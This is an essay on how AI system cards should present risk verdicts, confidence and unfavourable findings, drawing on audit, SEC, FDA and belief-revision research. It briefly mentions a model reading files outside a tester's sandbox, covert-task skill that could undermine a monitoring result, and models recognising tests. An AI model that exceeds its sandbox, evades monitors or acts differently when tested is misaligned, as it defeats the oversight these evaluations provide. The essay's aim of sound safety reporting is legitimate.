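Confidence needs its own line because "low risk" could describe a model that evaluators tested thoroughly or one they barely had time to examine. The stated risk and confidence must also be consistent. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who says one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in that judgment, and calls the combination nonsensical. Someone with poor evidence has no grounds for being almost certain. Similarly, a developer that reports a very low risk with low confidence is probably understating the risk, and a release committee should ask why.

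The fourth line has a precedent in the ODNI standards, under which analysts should identify, where appropriate, signs that would change a judgment if detected. Such a line would have helped readers of Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1, who had to work out for themselves that the model's skill at covert tasks might weaken the favourable monitoring result.

Readers could also misread this line. Auditors sometimes add a paragraph highlighting an important matter that the company has already disclosed properly. The IAASB's 2011 paper cites research in which readers typically saw these paragraphs as negative and equated them with a reservation about the accounts. A release committee could likewise take the fourth line as a sign that the testers don't believe their own verdict. The testers would need to say plainly whether the finding has already lowered their confidence or would change their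 view only if something else happened.

### Whether an early verdict colours the evidence

The main objection is that people who know the verdict will read the evidence differently. Suppose a model completes nine of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack and then gets stuck. A committee member who has already read that the risk is low may take this as confirmation, because the attack failed. Someone who hasn't seen the verdict might see a near miss and ask whether a second attempt would succeed. The developer usually wants to release the model and also writes the verdict, so this bias would tend to favour release.

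In its 2011 consultation on audit reports, the IAASB reported arguments for keeping the auditor's opinion after the paragraphs on responsibilities, so that people would read it in context.

Supporters of putting the verdict first reply that a neutral order helps only readers who reach the evidence. A procurement officer who stops on page ten of a report without an early verdict avoids the developer's influence, but learns neither the conclusion nor the reasons for it. The officer may then rely on the launch announcement, which is less candid than the system card. No order is completely neutral either, since something has to come first, and if that isn't the risk verdict, it may be praise for the model's coding.

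The case for putting the verdict first is convincing for buyers, journalists and most other readers of the public version, but less so for a release committee, whose members may have time to read everything and whose mistakes matter most. They could get the benefit of both orders by reading the main results first, writing down their own judgment of the risk, and only then reading the testers' verdict. If their judgment differed from the verdict, they could question the testers before deciding, which a journalist on a deadline usually cannot do.

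## The case for guaranteed prominence of unfavourable findings

A release committee can question the testers about a verdict, but readers of the public version see only what the developer chose to show them. Supporters of guaranteed prominence expect authors with a stake in a release to lead with good news unless a rule stops them, so they want unfavourable findings to have a fixed position and a minimum amount of space in the report.

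Developers' own documents partly support guaranteed prominence. Anthropic left Opus 5.5's poor refusal result out of the highlights in its launch announcement. OpenAI, however, opened its GPT-6.2 card with mostly unfavourable findings, apparently without any rule requiring this. Developers can evidently be candid by choice, but nothing obliges them to be as candid in the next card, or in the launch post that many customers will read instead.

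### Equal prominence for standard accounting figures

Companies listed in the United States report their profits under shared rules called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish adjusted figures that leave out costs they consider unusual, such as closing a factory. These figures can be informative, because a one-off cost may be a poor guide to next year's profit. But each company chooses what to leave out, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, is concerned that companies use such figures to make their results look better, according to Cooley's *Non-GAAP Financial Metrics and Disclosures* (2025).

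The SEC responded in 2003 with rules mandated by Congress, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. They require a company that gives an adjusted figure in a filing or an earnings release to give the most directly comparable GAAP figure "with equal or greater prominence".

The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) gives examples of what the regulator's staff would count as a breach. These include putting the adjusted figure before the GAAP figure, using bold or larger type for it, and calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP figure just as prominently. In practice, the GAAP figure therefore has to come first. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a letter in which SEC staff told a company to move its discussion of adjusted results after the GAAP ones.

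The SEC has enforced the rule even against a company that disclosed its losses. In May 2018, the security company ADT announced in a headline that its adjusted quarterly earnings had risen 7%. Three of the nine bullet points that followed gave adjusted figures, all of which had risen. ADT reported that its net loss had grown from $141 million to $157 million only in the second and sixth full paragraphs. The SEC's *In the Matter of ADT Inc* (2018) imposed a $100,000 penalty for this release and an earlier one. ADT accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the findings. By that standard, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 announcement was worse, because it left the refusal result out of its highlights and reported it in a separate document.

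Companies do rearrange their releases under regulatory pressure. In 2016, when SEC staff issued much of their guidance, the share of S&P 500 companies that made GAAP figures most prominent in their quarterly releases rose from 52% to 81% in one quarter, according to data from the research firm Audit Analytics cited in Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Action for Violation of Non-GAAP Equal or Greater Prominence Requirement*. This is evidence that companies complied, but finding out whether investors made better decisions would take experiments that vary the order of earnings news.

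The rule avoids disputes over which findings are unfavourable, because net income is guaranteed prominence whether it is a profit or a loss. AI developers couldn't simply copy this rule. They have no agreed set of tests, and so no standard score to report beside the one they prefer.

They could more easily copy the staff's guidance on consistency. A company that changes how it adjusts its figures from one period to the next may mislead investors unless it discloses and explains the change. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why its Opus 5.5 summary dropped the threshold it had used for Mythos 5.1's score on influence operations.

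### Reserved space for harms in medicine

US drug rules go further by putting the most serious warning before the product's uses. In 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products*, which added a summary called Highlights to the labels of new and recently approved drugs. The summary typically takes up half a page, according to DentistryIQ's *Understanding Drugs*.

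According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the Highlights of a drug label start with the drug's name, followed by any boxed warning, recent major changes, and then the drug's uses. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) limits the summary of a boxed warning to 20 lines and requires bold type, a box and a heading that includes the word "WARNING". Ordinary warnings and side effects come after the dosage. This keeps the top of the label free for exceptional dangers, so the label of a drug without a boxed warning opens much as its manufacturer would like.

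The FDA requires drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. The regulation, reproduced in OMB.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, bars advertisers from describing the benefits at length and the side effects only in passing. According to slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (2019), an advertisement may be misleading if its safety information isn't prominent and readable enough. In November 2023, the FDA issued a further rule requiring television and radio advertisements to present the main statement of risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner".

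Medical journals rely on guidance instead of law. Many ask authors to follow CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials. Its 2008 checklist for abstracts places important adverse events or side effects between the main outcome and the conclusion. A 2004 CONSORT extension on harms had already criticised vague phrases such as "generally well tolerated". Reserving a place for harms makes an omission easy to spot, but authors can still spin the abstract to make the results look better than the data warrant.

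These rules depend on review by someone other than the document's author. The FDA reviews a drug's label before the drug goes on sale, and a journal editor can send a manuscript back for revision, but no regulator or editor has to approve the first page of a system card.

### Key audit matters and where readers look

The reform that moved the audit opinion to the front also added a dedicated section for key audit matters. These are the matters the auditor considers most significant in that year's audit, chosen from those discussed with the people who oversee the company. They often involve difficult estimates by managers, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary. The auditor also describes how the audit dealt with each one. The section is mandatory only for listed companies, and the number of matters varies.

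Auditors use key audit matters to show readers where an error would be most likely or most serious. A key audit matter isn't necessarily bad news, since the auditor may have checked an estimate and found it reasonable. A safety evaluation report could similarly highlight, for example, a test that the model may have recognised as a test.

Eye-tracking experiments show that readers follow such pointers. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report*, recorded where accounting students looked as they read a company's accounts. They varied whether the audit report included key audit matters, whether it listed one or three, and whether it described the auditor's checks on each. Students who saw key audit matters reached the related parts of the accounts faster and gave them relatively more attention, but those who saw three paid less attention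 to the rest. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the auditor flagged the right things.

Professionals may read differently from students. *Going-Concern Uncertainty and Loan Officers' Information Search Behavior* (Järvinen, Myllymäki and colleagues) tested 39 loan officers at Danish and Finnish banks and obtained usable recordings from 35. Each officer decided whether to refinance a €2.9 million loan to a troubled department-store company. The researchers built the case from the accounts of a real Finnish company that had filed for reorganisation.

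Half the versions of the audit report included a going-concern paragraph, which warns that a company may not survive. Either one of the four biggest audit firms or an invented local firm had signed the report. The officers had to open the audit report first and could then read the rest in any order.

Officers who saw the warning spent an average of 50 milliseconds per character on it, while officers as a whole spent about 10 on the report's standard opening paragraphs. But the warning made them turn sooner to the passage on the company's debt restructuring only when a big firm had signed it, and they also read the warning more closely in that case.

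Officers' attention to the rest of the accounts fell only briefly, if at all. Among the first ten items they opened, officers who had a warning from a big firm spent less time on loans and working capital than those who had a clean report from the unknown firm. Järvinen and colleagues found no significant difference over the whole search, so the officers apparently caught up, although each session lasted no more than half an hour.

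The warning didn't make officers significantly more likely to refuse the loan. Those who read it from a big firm were the most likely to lend only part of the money, while those who read the same words from the unknown firm were more willing to lend all of it. Caution was probably sensible, given what happened to the real company. But the result is fragile, because each group had only eight to ten officers and the analysis used eight explanatory variables.

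For AI, this suggests that a warning in a guaranteed position might carry more weight from a respected outside tester than from an unknown one. Every warning in the study came from an auditor, so the results can't show how readers would treat a developer's own warning. They might distrust the developer, or find the warning more credible because it could cost the developer sales.

Evidence from real markets is less encouraging. *The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, 2025) reports mixed results from studies of how share prices and trading respond to these matters. In interviews for *'Standard KAMs', 'Canary KAMs', and 'Naughty KAMs'*, experienced investors said that they don't price the number or type of matters directly, although the matters can help them understand a company's risks.

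### Results with and without safeguards

An equal-prominence rule could naturally apply to AI developers' pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Pre-mitigation results measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and post-mitigation results measure what it does with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report both because either alone can mislead.

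Suppose testers ask three models for help with the same 100 steps from various cyberattacks and count how many steps each model completes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Steps completed without safeguards | Steps completed with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 40 |

B is safe mainly because it can't do much, while A is safe only as long as its safeguards hold. But a reader who sees only the results with safeguards will think A and B are equally safe. If attackers get past the safeguards on one step in ten, A completes about 12 steps on average (a tenth of 80 plus nine-tenths of 4) and B completes about 5. If someone steals the models and removes the safeguards entirely, A completes 80 and B completes 10.

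A reader who sees only the results without safeguards would instead think A and C are equally dangerous, although A's safeguards stop nearly everything and C's let through half of what the model can do. They might keep A off the market unnecessarily, or approve C because a similar-looking model caused no trouble.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the argument, Bowen's team tried the approach on four models then in use. They estimated capability with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

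| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Using both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates, the team could conclude that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards and that o1 looked safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers as long as nobody stole the model. The knowledge scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance rates alone don't show that o1 knew much more than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

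The demonstration is useful but rough. Bowen and colleagues had no access to model versions without safeguards, so they used the questions as a stand-in for a true pre-mitigation test, and knowing the chemistry is not the same as being able to make a weapon. They also chose their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as illustrations.

Their survey of company practice in early 2025 found large gaps in reporting. OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for o1. Anthropic reported capabilities using "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't clearly define the term. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, which is about as uninformative as "generally well tolerated" in a drug trial report. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation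 for R1.

Reporting has improved since then. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cards cover both dangerous capabilities and safeguards, so the problem is now more often how prominently each is reported. If each company had to put both kinds of result on its first page in the same type size, a buyer would be less likely to compare OpenAI's "Critical", which leaves out the effect of safeguards, with Anthropic's "low", which includes it.

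Full publication could show criminals which models are worth attacking or stealing, because it would detail what each model can do without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose capabilities before and after safeguards to approved government bodies. They say the public should at least be told whether the model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance.

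### What a prominence rule would cost

Readers get used to warnings, as they did to the standard cautions in the old audit report. *When Do Key Audit Matters Make Sense* (2020) cites psychological research finding that people process familiar material less thoroughly and look mostly for confirmation of what they already know. If every system card carries the same box about jailbreaks, regular readers will probably stop noticing it by the fourth or fifth card.

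Plain language may help only some readers. *The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability* reports an experiment in which readable wording made audit reports more informative for less sceptical investors when the issue was unfamiliar, and for more sceptical investors when it was familiar.

A better remedy is to copy the drug label, which lists recent major changes straight after the boxed warning. With a similar line in the Opus 5.5 card, readers would have learned that Anthropic had recently raised its rating of misalignment risk.

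A developer that fears blame for omissions may also list every risk it can think of. Each extra warning protects the company a little and makes the important ones harder to find. Drug advertising has had this problem. According to an FDA notice, print advertisements must summarise every risk concept in the drug's approved label, and in American magazines these summaries run to pages of small print. The 20-line limit on boxed warnings helps keep those warnings short, and an AI rule would need a limit too. The SEC is now trying to trim the wider regulation that includes its prominence rule. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the agency asked for comments in January 2026 and most wants specific ways to cut immaterial disclosures.

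A more serious drawback is that people may stop looking for bad news if they have to publish it prominently. The European Accounting Association's *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*, a research summary, describes higher audit fees, longer delays and experiments in which auditors may have become less sceptical. Managers who expected a disclosure also changed what they were willing to tell their auditors, not always for the better. An AI company could similarly drop a test that tends to produce embarrassing results, or give outside testers less access. A prominence rule would encourage this if it covered only the findings a company happens to have, so it would also have to specify which tests the company must run.

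People will also disagree about which findings are unfavourable. Mythos 5.1's overconfidence about laboratory work, for example, reassures a reader worried about weapons but alarms one who runs a biotechnology company. Even a very high danger score can work as advertising. Fadilpašić's headline about "how good" Astra was at cracking cybersecurity was a warning, but a security firm shopping for a model might have read it as a recommendation.

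Naming the required results in advance, as the SEC does with net income, would avoid most of these arguments, but a fixed list can't cover unexpected findings. No checklist of standard results would have included the incident in which Mythos 5.1 read files outside an external tester's sandbox. A prominence rule therefore also needs one space for findings that aren't on the list, and the developer shouldn't be the only one who decides what goes in it.

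## The case against a single headline score

GPT-4o's overall risk rating of "medium" came from its rating for persuasion, so a bank that saw only the overall rating could easily have overestimated how much the model would help hackers. Moving the label to the first page or printing it in bold would not have prevented this mistake. Critics of headline scores think that any single number or label leaves out information that a particular decision needs, and that a report should let each reader trace a claim to its evidence.

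Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest that policymakers ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have taken it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning, a claim that would require testing other subjects and kinds of question.

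Safety claims can likewise be broader than their tests support. "The safest model yet" would have been a fair summary of Claude Opus 5.5's behavioural audit, but not of its refusal results.

### Tracing one score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a working version of a traceable report. Their website, launched in June 2026, collects published test results for thousands of AI models and shows the basis for each result. They designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing people who run or use evaluations. The abstract reports 10 interviews, but the participant list has 12 entries.

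Most leaderboards list a model, a benchmark and a score. Evaluation Cards places each score at the end of a five-level path. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection of benchmarks presented together | Artificial Analysis |
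| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Someone who follows the path learns that 0.994 is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. They can also find that three organisations had reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel's team think differences in set-up are the likely cause. A company that wants the model to check engineering calculations would need to know which set-up resembles its own.

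The website adds four signals to help readers judge a result:

- Reproducibility covers whether the tester gave the basic settings that someone would need to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer.
- Completeness is the share of 28 descriptive fields, including the benchmark's purpose and known limitations, that have an entry.
- Provenance covers who reported the result, the developer or an outsider, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
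- Comparability warns of scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations.

Readers can switch between two views of the same records. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other policy readers, describes the same gap in a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### Gaps in the public record

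Readers can trace a score only if testers publish the details, and mostly they don't. Reuel's team applied their tool to 101,955 reported results and found that 96.5% of distinct results lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers supplied practically none of the basic settings and outside testers supplied about a sixth.

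Also, 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

The 98.2% figure shows that evaluators rarely check each other's results. It is easy to misread as developers evaluating their own models, but the single party is usually an outsider. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network that runs the website, now classes 92% of the site's results as third-party.

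Some of the gaps are also less serious than they look. Some models don't let users set temperature, one of the required settings, which controls how random a model's answers are. The software that matches benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a manual check, so it may have missed some second reports by treating one benchmark as two. The live website gives a lower figure for undisclosed settings, 78% of 134,652 results, but it uses a different checklist, so the drop doesn't show that reporting has improved.

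These are public benchmark results, whereas the risk verdict in a system card also draws on expert trials and tests of safeguards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers documents closer to system cards. It scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained the context of the tests. The average was 0.86. Reports did reasonably well on what the testers had examined (1.25) but badly on the testers' access to the model (0.35) and how they were chosen and paid (0.15).

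Staufer's team scored only disclosure, so a badly run test could score well if its report disclosed how it was run. Disclosure may also have improved since then. METR, for instance, disclosed how long it had spent evaluating Opus 5.5 and what it had not tested.

### The same model under different test conditions

A score can be fully documented and still be a poor guide to a different situation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions, according to the October revision of the study, which first appeared in March.

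A smaller experiment, with 4,400 responses from five of the models, used the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with a general knowledge test for comparison.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +20 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +5 |
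| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9 |

The format also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, scoring 57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus led 75% to 60%. A company choosing a model for an advice service could pick either one, depending on which format produced the headline score, although written answers are closer to what such a service provides.

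Part of the difference may come from the marking, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another AI model judged the written ones. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a fact about the measurement, not as evidence that the models behave more safely in one format. The gap is still a problem for someone who sees only a percentage, because they can't separate the effects of measurement from the models' behavior either.

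The main experiment varied the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it work in several steps or use tools. Two of the three scaffolds barely changed the overall results. The third, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points.

Much of that drop seems to have come from missing answer options. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question into separate model calls, those calls mostly left the options out. Gringras restored them in a follow-up test of five models, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4.

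Averaging across models hid even larger effects. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A firm that runs Opus in a map-reduce system would miss that 16.8-point drop if it looked only at the average.

A single benchmark's score can also hide a trade-off. The refusal benchmark counts both unnecessary refusals and dangerous compliance as failures. Its overall score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. That drop is what matters to a developer worried about misuse.

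ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators specify the configuration they tested. After Gringras's results, that looks like a minimum.

### What a composite safety score is worth

A developer could combine several benchmarks into one safety score, but the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks it chose. Without a scaffold, the models Gringras tested averaged 90.8% on bias, 83.5% on truthfulness, 74.5% on refusals and 33.8% on sycophancy. Weighting these equally gives a composite score of about 71%. Leaving out sycophancy raises it to 83%.

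Gringras also estimated how consistently a composite of the four would tell safer models from less safe ones. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.879.

The composite may be worthless, but the same range includes values that Gringras describes as "very good". Six models and four benchmarks are probably too few to show whether it is reliable. That uncertainty is a good reason not to let the score decide a release, as Gringras argues, but it doesn't prove that every composite is useless.

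The study has other limits. Gringras did not test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether those evaluations are equally sensitive to format. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built much of the test software, although the map-reduce result held up when that model was excluded (a drop of 5.6 points). The findings are also stronger evidence against averaged benchmark scores than against a verdict such as OpenAI's "Critical", which rests on several tests and expert judgment.

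### Coloured risk matrices

Organisations often summarise such judgments in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each square has a colour, usually green, amber or red. The matrix fits on one slide and needs no explanation, which is much of its appeal.

Suppose a risk matrix rates a yearly chance of 1 to 10% as medium and anything above that as high, and rates a loss of $1 million to $100 million as medium. A risk is amber if both ratings are medium, and red if one is high and the other is medium. The risks in this table are invented.

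| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Colour | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | Amber | $8.1 million |
| B | 2% | $2 million | Amber | $40,000 |
| C | 11% | $2 million | Red | $220,000 |

A and B have the same colour, although the average loss from A is about 200 times that from B. C looks more urgent than A but is far less urgent.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made both criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when the more severe problems are rarer, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

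AI risks plausibly fit that pattern, since models often make small factual errors and a catastrophe would be rare. But replacing the colours with exact probabilities would not solve the problem, because nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe with much precision.

### Safety cases

A safety case replaces the list of scores with an argument. The argument consists of a main claim, smaller claims that would together make it true, and evidence for each smaller claim. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long used safety cases to persuade regulators that a particular installation is safe enough to run.

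The main claim about the imaginary model with the cyberattack filters might be that it is very unlikely to help an unskilled person break into a well-defended company. This table sets out the argument.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block direct requests for help with an attack | Tests by two outside teams | Each team had only a week |
| Unskilled users can't get round the filters | One tester got past them in four hours, and the developer then changed them | Nobody has repeated the test |
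| Nobody can steal the model and remove the filters | A review of the company's security | The review did not cover contractors |

The main claim depends on all three supporting claims, so an excellent result on the first can't make up for a failure on the second, as it could in an average score. The format also puts the untested repair next to the claim it could undermine, where a release committee can ask about it. Anthropic's risk report partly takes this approach by stating conclusions in its headings and giving the evidence underneath.

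Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

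A safety case can also run to hundreds of pages, but its main claim serves as a headline. It can therefore open with the verdict, as long as readers can trace each part of the verdict to the evidence.

### What readers do without a headline

Defenders of headline scores reply that readers who don't get one will make their own. The interviews for Evaluation Cards partly support them. Every policy interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. Several participants liked the tool, and one was impressed by how much time it saved, but the team recruited them through its own contacts and has not yet tested whether the tool improves anyone's decisions.

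The EvalEval Coalition's website itself uses headline figures. According to the coalition's *Quickstart*, the summary view ranks each model against others on every benchmark and uses the median where there are several results. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a median would hide the spread from 84.7% to 98.9%, which shows why scores should be traced. A percentage near the top of each model's page also shows how much of the testing is well documented.

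The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns officials that the site does not certify any model as safe and that the headline score is rarely what matters. A hurried official could still take a high rank and a high documentation percentage as an endorsement. Reuel's team similarly worries that developers will pass off thorough documentation as evidence of rigorous testing.

Other readers will get their headline from the launch post or the press. The EvalEval Coalition tells journalists not to cite a launch blog as the source of a score, which suggests it expects some will, though it gives no figures on how many do.

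Tracing claims to evidence works for a release committee or a bank's security team, who have a specific use in mind and time to check the evidence, but a reporter with an hour to file a story still needs a verdict.

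## Whether the order of evidence changes trained readers' judgments

People who want the verdict first and people who want a guaranteed place for bad news both assume that the order of findings changes how readers judge them. Accounting researchers have tested this on working auditors and tax advisers since the late 1980s. An auditor who reaches a different conclusion because two documents were in a different order has made a mistake, and investors may lose money as a result.

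Most of these experiments test the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992.

### How the belief-adjustment model works

Hogarth and Einhorn assume that people take in evidence one item at a time. A reader starts from a current belief, moves it up or down after reading an item, and uses the result as the starting point for the next item:

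new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

Belief runs from 0 (the claim is certainly false) to 1 (it is certainly true). The reference point is what the reader compares the evidence with. When a reader is judging a claim such as "this model is safe to release", the reference point is 0, so evidence for the claim has a value between 0 and +1, and evidence against it has a value between −1 and 0.

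The weight of an item of evidence depends on what the reader already believes. Bad news is weighted by the current belief, and good news by one minus the current belief. Bad news therefore moves a nearly convinced reader more than good news of the same strength. This is called a contrast effect because an item counts for more when it conflicts with the reader's existing view.

Suppose a committee member starts undecided, at 0.5, and reads one test result worth +0.6 and another worth −0.6.

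| Order | After one result | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad news, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two results leave the reader doubtful in one order and fairly confident in the other. The later result has the greater effect, a pattern called recency.

The example assumes full sensitivity to evidence. For a less responsive reader, each weight is multiplied by a fraction. At half sensitivity, the final beliefs are 0.455 and 0.545, so the gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09. With one good item and one bad one, the gap is always the product of their effective strengths (0.6 × 0.6 at full sensitivity, 0.3 × 0.3 at half), whatever the reader's initial belief. Order should therefore matter a great deal when two conflicting findings are both strong, and hardly at all when both are weak.

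The order of the findings should not matter when they agree. Two favourable results worth +0.6 and +0.2 raise the reader's judgment from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order.

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence also depend on when people give their judgment. People either state a revised belief after every item (step-by-step judgment) or see all the evidence and answer once (end-of-sequence judgment).

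| Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | A push towards primacy | A push towards primacy |

Readers can hold a few simple pieces of evidence in mind and adjust their view once. Complex evidence takes up too much memory for that, so they revise their view after each piece, even when nobody asks them to. In a long series, people respond less and less to new evidence, so early evidence has more influence.

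OpenAI's seven opening highlights for GPT-6.2 are a short series of complex items, while the full system card is a very long series. The theory therefore predicts that the last highlight will have extra influence on someone who reads only the highlights, and that the early chapters will have extra influence on someone who reads the whole card.

### Experiments on auditors and tax advisers

Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and realistic audit cases. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable. With two conflicting pieces of evidence, order affected only the auditors who gave a judgment after each one. With four, it also affected those who gave a single judgment at the end. These results are close to what Hogarth and Einhorn predicted.

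Two later experiments give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016) asked auditors from one of the four biggest firms in Germany to judge how likely a struggling company was to stay in business for the next twelve months. The researchers based the case on a real audit and included three years of accounts.

In one experiment, 161 auditors with an average of almost 11 years' experience gave a starting estimate, then read two encouraging and two worrying items, revising their estimate after each. Those who read the encouraging items last raised their estimates from 55.0% to 63.4%, while those who read the worrying items last lowered theirs from 52.7% to 48.7%. The difference between the two changes was 12.4 percentage points. The auditors understood the evidence, mistaking encouraging items for worrying ones,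 or the reverse, less than 2% of the time.

In the other experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer items and gave one final estimate. Their estimates rose by 0.8 points when the good news came last and fell by 10.9 when the bad news came last, a difference of 11.7 points. Reading everything before answering apparently did not prevent the order from affecting their estimates. However, these auditors also had more to read, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of waiting until the end to answer.

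A 12-point shift could change the judgment in a close case, but it would not do so for a company that is clearly failing or clearly healthy. In the first experiment, the average estimates ended on opposite sides of 50%.

Order can also change the advice that professionals give. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, asked tax professionals about an ambiguous tax treatment. The order of the information affected how reasonable they thought the treatment was and whether they would recommend it, but the client's preference affected neither. In a related study, *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the same team found that order swayed only the experienced advisers, and the client's wishes swayed only the inexperienced ones. An AI evaluator could likewise be independent of the developer and still be influenced by the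 order of the evidence.

### What makes the effect smaller

Not every experiment on auditors has found a recency effect. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, Kennedy found none among professional auditors. She did find one among business students, but it disappeared when they had to justify their judgments to others. Kennedy suspects auditors are so used to justifying their work that they take extra care even when they don't have to justify it.

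Koch and colleagues offer another explanation, that Kennedy's task may have been easy enough for auditors to consider all the evidence together. Kennedy's auditors read eight items averaging about 13 words, with no background story, while Koch and colleagues' auditors read a full case plus eight items averaging about 73 words. Reading a system card is much closer to the second, harder task.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience reduces recency effects in auditors. *Recency effects in belief revision* (Messier and Tubbs, 1994) found that it did, but *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* (Jensen, Lew and Chan, 1996) found that the effect seemed no smaller among experienced auditors. *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice*, a study of how auditors decide which errors are large enough to matter, found recency effects in both the newest and the most senior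 staff.

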